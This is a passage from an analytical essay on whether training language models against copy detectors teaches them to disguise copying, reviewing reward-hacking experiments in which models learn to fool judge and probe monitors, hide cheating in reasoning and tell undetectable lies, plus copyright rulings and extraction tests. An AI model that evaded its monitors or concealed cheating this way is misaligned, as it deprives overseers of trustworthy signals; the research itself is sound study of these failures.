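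Another part of the explanation is that overall accuracy doesn't show how many cheats a monitor misses. A successful cheat earns 3.5 points, minus 3 if the monitor catches it. An honest attempt earns 0.5 points, plus 3 if it succeeds. About 35% of honest attempts succeeded when cheating became common. Wong and colleagues compare the average rewards for the 90% monitor. The other rows below apply the same calculation to the real monitors, using the paper's pre-training error rates.

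| Monitor | Cheats caught | Honest work flagged | Average reward for cheating | Average reward for trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 3.50 | 1.55 |
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Random errors, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Judge, 86% accurate | 67% | 4% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe, 76% accurate | 51% | 10% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

The probe missed so many cheats that cheating earned more reward than not cheating from the start, so its failure can be explained without evasion. The judge's failure is harder to explain this way. Under the judge, cheating and not cheating initially earned about the same reward, whereas the 70% monitor left cheating with a clear advantage, yet the judge did no better than that monitor.

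Evasion would explain this, and Wong and colleagues found direct signs of it. In three runs that they examined more closely, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges, which were not used in training, fell by 30% to 34% on the same outputs. Text that presented a cheat as legitimate work also became more common, and the share of cheating answers with one such feature rose from 5% to 29%. Each feature correlated only weakly with the judge's mistakes, so no single feature explains the drop in accuracy.

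A comparison between judges also points to learned evasion. Before training, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B caught the same share of cheats and had almost the same rate of false alarms, so the initial incentives were nearly the same. After training, the model penalized by GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems, and the one penalized by Qwen3 235B solved 12.7%. Wong and colleagues caution that they tested few judges, but a judge's accuracy before training was evidently a poor guide to how well it would work once a model was trained against it.

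The order of learning in the probe runs resembles Kassem's. The models first exploited mistakes that the probe already made. Once cheating had become common, they also shifted their internal activations so that the probe's scores fell. Only the first kind of evasion has a direct counterpart with copy detectors, because they read only text. Baker and colleagues (2025), cited by Wong and colleagues, found that penalizing signs of cheating in a model's written reasoning can lead the model to conceal the cheating there without stopping it.

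### How strong the penalty should be

The same arithmetic gives a range of useful penalties. Suppose a successful answer earns 1, a cheat always succeeds, and an honest attempt succeeds with probability *p*. A monitor catches a share *d* of cheats, wrongly flags a share *f* of honest answers, and subtracts λ each time. Cheating then earns 1 − λ*d* on average, and trying earns *p* − λ*f*. Nonsense that the monitor never flags earns 0. Honest work pays best only if

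$$\frac{1-p}{d-f} < \lambda < \frac{p}{f}$$

Below this range, cheating earns more reward than an honest attempt, and above it, false alarms reduce the reward for honest attempts so much that even nonsense earns more. With a success rate of 35%, the range for the 90% monitor is 0.8 to 3.5. No penalty works for the 70% monitor, because the lower limit (1.6) is higher than the upper limit (1.2). The formula also assumes that *d* stays fixed. If the model learns which cheats escape, *d* falls, the lower limit rises, and a penalty that was initially strong enough stops working.

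Wong and colleagues' results broadly follow this pattern. They measured a monitor's share of the training signal by dividing the average penalty in the first 20 steps by the rest of the reward. Runs with a larger ratio ended less often in hacking or degenerate output (a correlation of −0.65). Light penalties, at half the reward for a correct program, did nothing to stop the cheating. But when the monitor was a probe, a larger ratio also went with a greater shift in activations, though this correlation was weaker (0.24 in magnitude).

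The harshest setup doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the probe's score, so almost every answer lost some points. In 40% of those runs, the model stopped solving problems and wrote empty, trivial or garbled answers instead. When most answers to a prompt lose points, a worthless answer that avoids the penalty scores higher than the others, and GRPO reinforces it. This could also explain the question marks and repeated words that Kassem saw after too much training. Only 12 of the 670 runs overall collapsed this way, all on the programming task.

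False alarms can also teach evasion to a model that isn't cheating. In one run with a very sensitive probe, the model never began to hack, but about 60% of its early answers set off the probe. During training, its activations shifted until the alarms almost stopped. Afterwards, the probe caught 48% of cheats in a separate test set, down from 89%. A copy detector that often flags ordinary phrases could similarly train a model, before it has copied any memorized text, to avoid whatever sets off the detector.

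Screening, a gentler option, removes suspicious answers from training without penalizing them. Screening with probes prevented the shift in activations, but some models still learned to cheat in ways the probe missed. Even when Wong and colleagues used the true labels, screening failed in four of ten runs. Those labels covered only cheats that had replaced a correct solution, so failed attempts at cheating, and correct programs that also tampered with the tests, stayed in training and sustained the cheating. Screening out exact copies would likewise leave near-copies in the training data for the algorithm to reinforce.

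Task difficulty also mattered. When Wong and colleagues replaced the problems with easier ones, only 60% of the unmonitored runs ended in hacking. A model that can often earn the reward by solving the problems gains less from using the loophole.

They then applied these lessons to the other two tasks, using more sensitive thresholds, easier examples, a more capable judge, and screening for the probes. The table shows, in percentage points, how much less the models cheated than with no monitor.

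| Task | Monitor | Simple penalty | Improved design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to patients | Probe | No reduction | 22.4 |
| Answers to patients | Judge | Some reduction | 23.2 |
| Biographies | Probe | No reduction | 9 |
| Biographies | Judge | No reduction | 86.2 |

On the medical task, both improved designs reduced cheating to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The improved judge's result on the biography task is impressive, but the measure of cheating misses many unsupported claims, because a biography counted as cheating only if it was very detailed and less than 20% of its claims were supported. The average share of supported claims rose from 11% to 32% with this judge, compared with 49% for a model trained without the extra reward for detail. The improved probe failed on the biography task, probably because the cheating changed: it caught 68% of invented biographies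 before training, but only about 30% of those that appeared during training.

### Lie detectors that only label the data

A monitor can also influence training less directly, by helping determine which of two answers is labeled better. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested this with 65,000 questions, each paired with a truthful and a deceptive answer. Their lie detector read the activations of an unmodified copy of the model, so the trained model could fool it only by writing different text, as with a copy detector.

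In the simulation, a careful reviewer checks the answers that the detector flags, and a careless reviewer, who prefers a convincing lie, checks the rest. An undetected lie scores 2 points, a truthful answer 1, and a detected lie −1. These scores determine how often each answer wins its comparison. A reward model trained on the results then provides the reward for GRPO.

If the detector caught a share *t* of lies at random, a lie would be worth 2 − 3*t* points on average, and telling the truth would be worth more once *t* exceeded one third. (The reward model learns from comparisons rather than from the points themselves, which raises the break-even rate to about 38%.) But when the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, the trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B lied in the great majority of their answers. One trained with a detector that caught 57% of lies lied 93% of the time, and nearly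 all its answers scored below the detection threshold. The models had learned which lies the detector misses, so its average detection rate greatly overstated how well it would deter lying.

The model lied less when the detector caught more lies. With a detector that caught 95% of them, 8% of the model's answers were deceptive. A stronger KL penalty also reduced lying, almost to zero with a detector that caught about 70%. DPO kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. It trains on fixed pairs of answers, so the model can't try its own variations and learn which ones succeed. A copying penalty applied through fixed pairs might therefore be less likely to teach evasion than one applied through reinforcement learning, provided that the preferred answers are not disguised copies.

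*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with Llama models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning and holding each model at the same KL divergence from its starting point. With detectors that caught 99% of lies, the share of answers that were deceptive and escaped a fixed detector fell from 34% for the smallest model to 14% for the largest. This is encouraging because larger models might be expected to find more loopholes, although the largest had only one run. Automatically rejecting every suspicious answer worked about as well as using a careful reviewer.

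The method depends on training the detector on data similar to what it will judge. At high detection rates, a detector trained on other models' answers flagged more than half of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's truthful answers. Detectors trained on a different dataset flagged over 30% of the Qwen models' truthful answers while catching 90% of lies.

The larger models' honesty came partly from lying less before reinforcement learning began, since the KL limit kept them close to that behaviour. At lower detection rates, their reward models favoured undetected lies more strongly than the smaller models' did, which should have made them lie more. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that the reward model and the starting model usually contributed about equally to the final rate of deception.

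The reverse is true in copying experiments. Kassem's training started from a model that recited the passages, so the KL penalty kept the trained model close to one that copied. To get the benefit seen here, a developer would need a reference model that doesn't copy, such as one never trained on the protected texts.

### A reward for looking like legal writing

The lie detector and the judge tried to assess what an answer does. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, used a reward that ignores this entirely. They trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded three surface features:

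$$r = 1.0\,\tilde{c} + 0.7\,\tilde{l} + 0.3\,\tilde{w}$$

The terms stand for the number of citations, the number of legal expressions and the length in words. Each is measured relative to what the original model wrote, and capped. The reward does not depend on whether the answer is correct, or whether there is an answer at all.

On 320 test questions, citations and legal expressions each became more than ten times as frequent, and the average length rose from 107 to 193 words. Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, mainly because the model stopped giving answers; the share of outputs with a properly formatted answer dropped from 90.0% to 10.9%. When the model did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% before, but the 65.7% is based on only about 35 answers.

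Sahoo and Shenk point out that many outputs probably ran out of space before reaching the answer, which is a simpler explanation than the model learning to avoid committing itself. The instructions put the answer at the end, and outputs were limited to 256 tokens, but the reward kept rising up to about 308 words, more than fits within that limit. The experiment used only one training run, and a test with a higher limit would settle the question. Under either explanation, the reward did not preserve qualities it didn't measure. Sahoo and Shenk suggest placing the answer first, capping the reward for length and adding a reward for correctness.

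The researchers' own warning measure also failed. It was meant to score how lawyerly an output looked, but the score depended almost entirely on length. Training pushed it close to its maximum for nearly every output, so it could no longer separate good answers from bad ones. A developer who penalizes n-gram overlap and then tests the model with BLEU risks the same mistake, because the two measures count many of the same things.

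### When would copying be worth hiding?

The errors of an n-gram matcher are entirely systematic. A copy with every tenth word replaced always passes a 10-gram check, so *d* in the penalty formula is zero for such copies. No penalty can discourage them, and raising λ only increases the penalty on honest text that the matcher flags by mistake.

Near-copies also meet both conditions that Egashira and colleagues identified. Ippolito and colleagues' filter experiments showed that near-copies are often among a model's likely outputs before any training against a detector. Rewording can also preserve a passage's facts and meaning, so it need not interfere with a reward for good answers.

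Varying the detector would make its errors less predictable. For example, a developer could draw *n* at random from 4 to 10 for each output. A copy with every tenth word replaced would then escape detection only when *n* is 10, or one time in seven. But this would mainly protect against light alterations, because a free paraphrase would still pass every time. Short n-grams would also flag more ordinary phrases.

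The reward-hacking experiments rewarded models for cheating or lying. A successful cheat earned 3.5 points, against about 1.55 for an honest attempt, and an undetected lie earned 2 points, against 1 for the truth. In the copying case, Kassem's main reward gave models nothing for keeping memorized text, so near-copies may appear early because they are easy to reach and vanish later because nothing sustains them.

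An accuracy reward can make it more rewarding for a model to reword a memorized passage than to forget it. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and the model answers correctly if it uses the passage but only with probability *p* if it doesn't. If the detector never catches the reworded passage, using it raises the expected reward by 1 − *p*. This gain is close to zero for a widely known fact. It is almost the full reward for a detail that appears in only one article, so training favours keeping and rewording the passage that contains it.

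A model may already remember many of the math problems on which developers reward it. Gupta and Joshi report a test in which models saw the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a widely used benchmark, and had to complete the text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of the problems, and Llama 3.1 8B reconstructed 3.8%. A model that remembers a problem may not remember its solution, and researchers still disagree about how much memory contributes to Qwen's gains in training. But if a model does remember solutions, a reward for correct answers encourages recall, and a penalty on matching words would not remove that incentive.

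A fluency reward is a weaker incentive to disguise copied text. A reward based on perplexity under the original model favours memorized passages, and lightly reworded copies keep some of that advantage. But current models can already write fluent prose without copying, so they have little to gain from a disguised copy, and Kassem's fluency term didn't make the outputs more similar to the source. A reward for literary quality could be a stronger incentive, since a skilled novelist's passage may well be better than anything the model would otherwise write.

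Pham and colleagues' experiment fits this account. Their models could earn the full reward by writing their own sentences, and close paraphrases mostly became rarer. Easier problems reduced cheating in Wong and colleagues' experiment, seemingly for the same reason. Neither experiment penalized models for using memorized text they needed for their answers. To test that case, researchers could teach a model invented facts through a single repeated article, reward correct answers about them, and penalize overlap with the article's wording. A second model could learn the same facts from many different texts. If the first model closely paraphrased the article much more often than the second, the penalty would have taught it to disguise the article's text.

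## Does a paraphrase that passes the detector still count as copying?

A model that rewords a memorized passage to avoid a penalty has evaded the detector, but this may be what its developer wanted. Suppose the passage is a news report about a hospital. Copyright protects an author's expression but not facts or ideas, so a developer worried about lawsuits could call the paraphrase a success. It would still be a failure for a developer who wanted the model to credit its sources. If the report gave a patient's name and diagnosis, rewording it would not protect the patient's privacy.

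According to *CopyBench* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2024), rules against plagiarism are mainly academic and require crediting other people's ideas, while copyright law restricts the use of an author's particular expression. Paraphrasing facts without credit can therefore be plagiarism but not infringement, and a long quotation can infringe even with full credit. The table applies US copyright law and the other two standards to four outputs.

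| Output | Copyright | Plagiarism | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts from a news article in new words, no source given | Usually allowed | Violation | Depends on the facts |
| A novel's plot retold scene by scene in new words, no source given | May infringe | Violation | No problem |
| A long exact quotation with its source | May infringe | Allowed | Depends on the facts |
| A private person's diagnosis in new words | Usually allowed | Rarely matters | Violation |

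For fiction, nobody can say in advance exactly where infringement begins. Chen and colleagues quote a 1930 US ruling, *Nichols v. Universal Pictures*, in which the court explained that protection can't stop at the literal text, or "a plagiarist would escape by immaterial variations". An output with no n-gram overlap may therefore still infringe. But the court also described how a plot becomes more general as its incidents are left out, until only an idea remains, which anyone may use. The playwright who sued lost because the film shared little more with her play than a general theme.

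### Copying a story without its sentences

CopyBench tests for both literal and non-literal copying in fiction. In the test of literal copying, a model continues a 200-word passage from one of 16 books. The output counts as a copy if its ROUGE-L score against the book's next 50 words is above 0.8.

Non-literal copying means reusing a work's events or characters in different words. To measure it, Chen and colleagues took 118 novels that have CliffsNotes study guides and had GPT-4 list about 20 significant events from each guide's summary. The model being tested receives the opening of a story based on one of these events and must continue it as an original story. A smaller model then checks which of the listed events occur in the story. If more than five do, the story counts as event copying. A program also searches the story for exact character names that weren't in the prompt, and more than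 three count as character copying.

When people checked a sample of the stories, about a third of the events that the automatic check had reported weren't in them. When the check for names reported one, it was right 93% of the time, so the character scores are more reliable.

The table shows results for several versions of Llama. The last column is a score from 0 to 100 for answering questions about the books.

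| Model | Literal copying (%) | Event copying (%) | Character copying (%) | Fact recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 18.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5 | 6.9 | 15.6 | 40.0 |
| The same, told not to copy | 11.0 | 5.9 | 15.0 | 39.9 |
| The same, with MemFree | 0.6 | 7.2 | 15.5 | 40.0 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0.2 | 1.2 | 4.2 | 30.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.4 | 4.0 | 10.3 | 30.1 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 21.2 |
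| Llama 2 70B Tulu-DPO | 0.4 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 28.8 |

All three kinds of copying increased with model size. In Llama 3, literal copying grew about fiftyfold from the small model to the large one, while event and character copying roughly tripled. The small model almost never reproduced a passage, so a test that checked only wording would have missed nearly all of its copying.

MemFree, the filter that blocks matching n-grams during generation, removed most of the literal copying but left non-literal copying unchanged. The result shows that a filter on wording offers no protection against non-literal copying, since a story can reuse a novel's plot without containing an n-gram for the filter to block. It doesn't show that blocked passages came back as paraphrases, because the literal and non-literal scores come from different prompts.

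Further training had mixed effects. Meta's own instruction-tuned versions of Llama did less of every kind of copying. With Tulu-DPO, a version trained on public data, event copying fell in the 70-billion-parameter model but rose from 0.3% to 1.5% in the 13-billion-parameter one, or from about 5 stories to about 27 if each of the 1,770 prompts produced one story. After instruction tuning, Mixtral 8x7B copied fewer passages (0.1%, down from 1.0%) but more events (2.0%, up from 1.3%).

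OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo likewise copied text literally less often than GPT-3.5 Turbo (0.4% against 2.0%), but more often reused events (3.4% against 1.5%) and characters (4.5% against 1.4%). Training against copying could produce this pattern if it suppressed recitation but left the model's stored information about the plots intact. But GPT-4 Turbo also stored more information about the books, and the two models differ in too many ways to attribute the pattern to any one cause.

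These scores also don't show that a model memorized the novels themselves, because it could have learned famous plots from reviews, fan sites and study guides. An opening that resembles a well-known scene makes the model more likely to continue with what happens next in that scene. Novels published after the model's training data ends would be a useful baseline, since any shared events would be due to coincidence or storytelling convention.

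### Why a broader detector is hard to build

*ISACL*, by Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), provides such a baseline for wording. When Llama 3.1 70B continued passages from books published in 2025, after its training data ended, the average ROUGE-L was 0.11, and no output scored above 0.20. A high score on an older book is therefore clearly above the baseline. These experiments have no comparably clean baseline for plots.

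The main experiment in *ISACL* tests whether a small classifier can predict copying before a model writes anything. The model reads a prompt, and the classifier uses the resulting internal activations to predict whether the continuation will match the source. For the test, Zhang and colleagues kept the 30% of outputs with the highest ROUGE-L scores and the 30% with the lowest, and left out the ambiguous ones in between.

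For literal copying by Llama 3.1 70B, the classifier was right 91.9% of the time, or 94.5% when it also received the true continuation. For non-literal copying, it was right 47% to 63% of the time, depending on the prompt and the reference information. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

The gap probably overstates the difference in difficulty. The non-literal dataset was smaller, and Zhang and colleagues appear to have sorted its examples by ROUGE as well. ROUGE measures shared wording, which makes it a poor way to label copied plots, so the classifier may have had little to learn from. The literal test also had an advantage because its prompts were passages from the books.

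To catch a paraphrase, a detector has to respond to shared content, but a lawful summary shares content too. Even a better classifier would therefore need a definition of copying that separates the two. This is especially difficult for news. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) notes that the articles in the publishers' lawsuits against the company include a TV schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics and a list of snowfall totals in Colorado. Any accurate report of those totals will resemble the list.

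False alarms are also a serious problem when copying is rare. Suppose 200 of 20 million conversations contain an infringing paraphrase. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others will flag 180 infringing conversations and about 20,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms will be correct. If a developer penalized a model during training for outputs this detector flagged, the model would mostly learn to avoid summaries, names and figures.

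CopyBench found that the models that remembered more about the books also copied more. In Llama 2 70B Chat, event and character copying fell by more than 80%, but fact recall fell by 30%. In Tulu-DPO, event copying fell by 46% and character copying by 67%, while fact recall fell by only 4%. So a model can copy less without forgetting what happens in a book, at least up to a point.

### What courts have decided about reworded text

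Output safeguards have mattered mostly in US rulings about training. In June 2025, two federal judges in California held that fair use, an exception to copyright, allowed companies to copy books to train language models. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, note that the judge in one of the cases, *Kadrey v. Meta*, stressed how little evidence the plaintiffs had offered of harm to the market for their books.

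In the other case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the authors did not allege that infringing text had reached users. Judge William Alsup noted that Anthropic had put filtering software between its model and the public, and he wrote that infringing outputs would have made this a different case. In *Kadrey*, Judge Vince Chhabria cited tests in which Llama reproduced no more than about 50 words from any of the authors' books, even with prompts designed to extract them. Both judges gave weight to the absence of copied wording, but neither had to decide whether a model that closely paraphrases a novel should be treated the same way.

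In its May 2025 report, the US Copyright Office similarly treated effective limits on the output of protected material as favouring fair use, especially on the question of how much of a work the developer used. OpenAI relies on the same idea, citing the Google Books ruling, in which the court considered how much text the public could see rather than how much Google had scanned.

Judge Sidney Stein, who is hearing the combined lawsuits against OpenAI in New York, has considered reworded outputs. According to OpenAI, he rejected the news publishers' claim that its models infringe by summarizing the facts in their articles, because works that share only facts and ideas are not substantially similar in law. But Lemley and Cooper report that in 2025 he declined to dismiss the claim that some outputs were too similar to the publishers' articles.

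In the authors' case, by contrast, Stein ruled in October 2025 that a reasonable jury could find ChatGPT's outputs substantially similar to the work of George R.R. Martin, who wrote *A Game of Thrones* (described in Syracuse Law Review's *OpenAI Gets Denied Dismissal in Copyright Infringement Claim*). The outputs included a plot summary and an outline for a sequel. The ruling only let the claim continue, and OpenAI can still argue fair use.

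The two results are consistent because copyright doesn't protect the facts in an article, but it can protect the characters and events Martin invented. Training that rewards a model for keeping the content and changing the words could therefore protect a developer against a newspaper's claim while leaving it exposed to a novelist's.

OpenAI responds that its summaries resemble the free ones all over the internet and don't replace the books. This argument is in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) for the authors' case, a separate brief from the one with the same title in the news case. OpenAI also points out that the authors admit ChatGPT doesn't give users excerpts of their books. But the low rate of exact copying doesn't address the authors' complaint about summaries, because they aren't complaining about exact copies.

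Courts have also limited what counts as infringement. In 2024 a California court dismissed the claim that every output of a model infringes the copyright in the books it trained on, even if the output doesn't resemble them.

Stein has not yet decided whether OpenAI's training was fair use. The parties asked him in September 2026 to rule without a trial, and on November 6 he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026).

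The Munich Regional Court ruled in November 2025 that ChatGPT's reproduction of song lyrics in its outputs infringed copyright. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, brought the case. The court found that the original elements of the lyrics were recognizable in the outputs. Under that standard, changing a few words would not avoid infringement.

The EU published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers who sign its copyright chapter commit to appropriate safeguards against outputs that reproduce protected training content in an infringing way. The commitment doesn't set a threshold of matching words, so an output can pass a developer's n-gram check and still be one the developer has committed to guard against.

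### Are the weights themselves a copy?

All of this concerns a model's output. If the law treats the weights as containing a copy of a book, the developer could infringe copyright even if the model never recites or paraphrases the book, so suppressing that output would no longer be enough.

European courts have reached opposite results on whether a model can itself be a copy of works it was trained on. The Munich court found that ChatGPT's model contained the song lyrics. In the same month, the English High Court held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that Stable Diffusion, which generates images, was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. The decisions involved different laws and different models, and in the Munich case the lyrics had appeared in outputs. Lemley and Cooper write that US courts haven't ruled on this question. US courts have rejected only the broader claim that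 a model is a derivative work of everything it trained on.

Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that weights can be a copy, since a model must contain any long passage that someone can extract from it. Copyright has never required a copy to be in a form that people can read directly. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining regurgitation* that the Copyright Office cited them for the point that learned patterns range from abstract to very specific. The most specific patterns are the memorized text itself.

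OpenAI argues that a model stores no particular excerpt. On this view, the weights hold knowledge of language, and recitation is a rare fault in how the model uses it. That account fits most training text, but it doesn't explain where a recited passage of several hundred words comes from.

Lemley and Cooper stress a different difficulty, which is that generation often involves chance. The statute doesn't say whether something that might produce a work already contains a copy of it. They expect courts to take a functional approach, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if extracting that work is straightforward. They call this unsatisfying as policy but the most likely outcome under current law. (Lemley has represented the defendants in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, and Cooper also co-wrote *The Files are in the Computer*.)

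Under that test, the same book could be a copy in one model and not in another. Rijo reports that Stanford researchers tried to extract *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from commercial systems. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned 76.8% of the book without any attempt to bypass its safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned 95.8%, but only after 258 such attempts, and GPT-4.1 returned about 4% after 5,179. Extraction looks straightforward for Gemini but not for GPT-4.1, and Claude's case could be argued either way.

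Under the functional approach, developers would therefore get credit for suppressing text even if it were still in the weights. The method of extraction would also matter. Fine-tuning on unrelated novels can bring back books that a model no longer reproduces, and a court would have to decide whether that counts as straightforward extraction.

### Twenty-four copies in 20 million conversations

OpenAI's main evidence about ordinary use comes from a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, which it had to give the publishers. Its expert searched them for the publishers' articles and found 24 verbatim reproductions, a rate of 0.00012%. OpenAI reported this in its September 4, 2026 brief and used it again on October 23, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026).

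OpenAI's two briefs also report several attempts to provoke copying:

| Test | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about 710 articles | 68,000 outputs | No copies |
| Adversarial prompts about 19 articles | 9,400 prompts | 2.3% of the articles' content on average |
| Publishers' extraction tests | Over 250 million prompts | Parts of under 2.6% of the articles, averaging under 4.4% of each |
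| Authors' extraction test on books | 5.3 million prompts | Longest copied passage 1,899 words |

The publishers' experts found similar rates in real conversations, from 0.000002% to 0.00011%. The longest passages were 29 and 43 words long. For books, OpenAI's expert found 14 exact or near-exact copies in the same sample. The authors found 31 in a larger sample of 108 million conversations.

Exact copying was very rare in this sample, and nobody seriously disputes the count. At the same underlying rate, chance could plausibly have produced about 15 to 36 cases, which would barely change that conclusion. But the total number of copies depends on how much people use ChatGPT. At this rate, ten billion conversations would contain about 12,000. The extraction results also look larger in absolute terms, since the lawsuits involve 10.8 million articles, according to PPC Land, and 2% of those would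 be more than 200,000.

The publishers dispute the sample. In a motion from July 2026, before OpenAI had filed the count, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations and replaced about 10% of those selected for the sample. They say this left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had searched the web, when it works directly from current articles. They asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to find that complete logs would have shown substantial copying. If the allegations are right, the low rate could reflect which conversations survived. The agreement between the two sides' experts would not rule this out, since both searched what was left.

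The publishers filed a brief on the same day OpenAI repeated its count. They argue that neither training on their articles nor retrieving them from the web is fair use, and that they never gave implied permission (PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026)). A low rate of recitation doesn't rebut their objection to the original copying.

Even a perfect sample could not show what the models do with memorized text, because OpenAI designed its safeguards to prevent what its expert counted. OpenAI says it removes exact and near-exact duplicate passages from the training data, adjusts pretraining to discourage memorization, and trains finished models to recognize and refuse requests for copyrighted text. It also says it uses a Bloom filter to compare outputs with passages that internal tests had shown to be easy to extract. When ChatGPT searches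 the web, OpenAI also limits how many words from one source can appear in an answer.

Refusal training should mainly teach models to suppress memorized text, but a reworded passage can pass both the filter and the word limit. A count of verbatim matches would be close to zero whether the models had forgotten the articles, refused to recite them or paraphrased them.

A looser standard might find more copying. OpenAI (2025) told the court in November 2025 that the publishers themselves had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of the 20 million conversations might support their claim. That is 200 to 1,200 conversations, compared with 24 exact copies. But "might support" is very loose, and the publishers made the estimate before they received the sample, so the difference can't be treated as a count of paraphrases.

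To count paraphrases properly, researchers would need a better similarity score. They would also have to separate out conversations in which ChatGPT paraphrases an article it has just found on the web, because those paraphrases aren't evidence that it memorized the article.

Older conversations could make the comparison more informative. In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it introduced its filter (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026)). If close paraphrases of the articles became more common as exact copies became rarer, that would suggest evasion on a scale that no laboratory experiment has tested. But OpenAI changed its models over those years, and people changed what they asked, so the comparison would be convincing only for similar requests to the same model.
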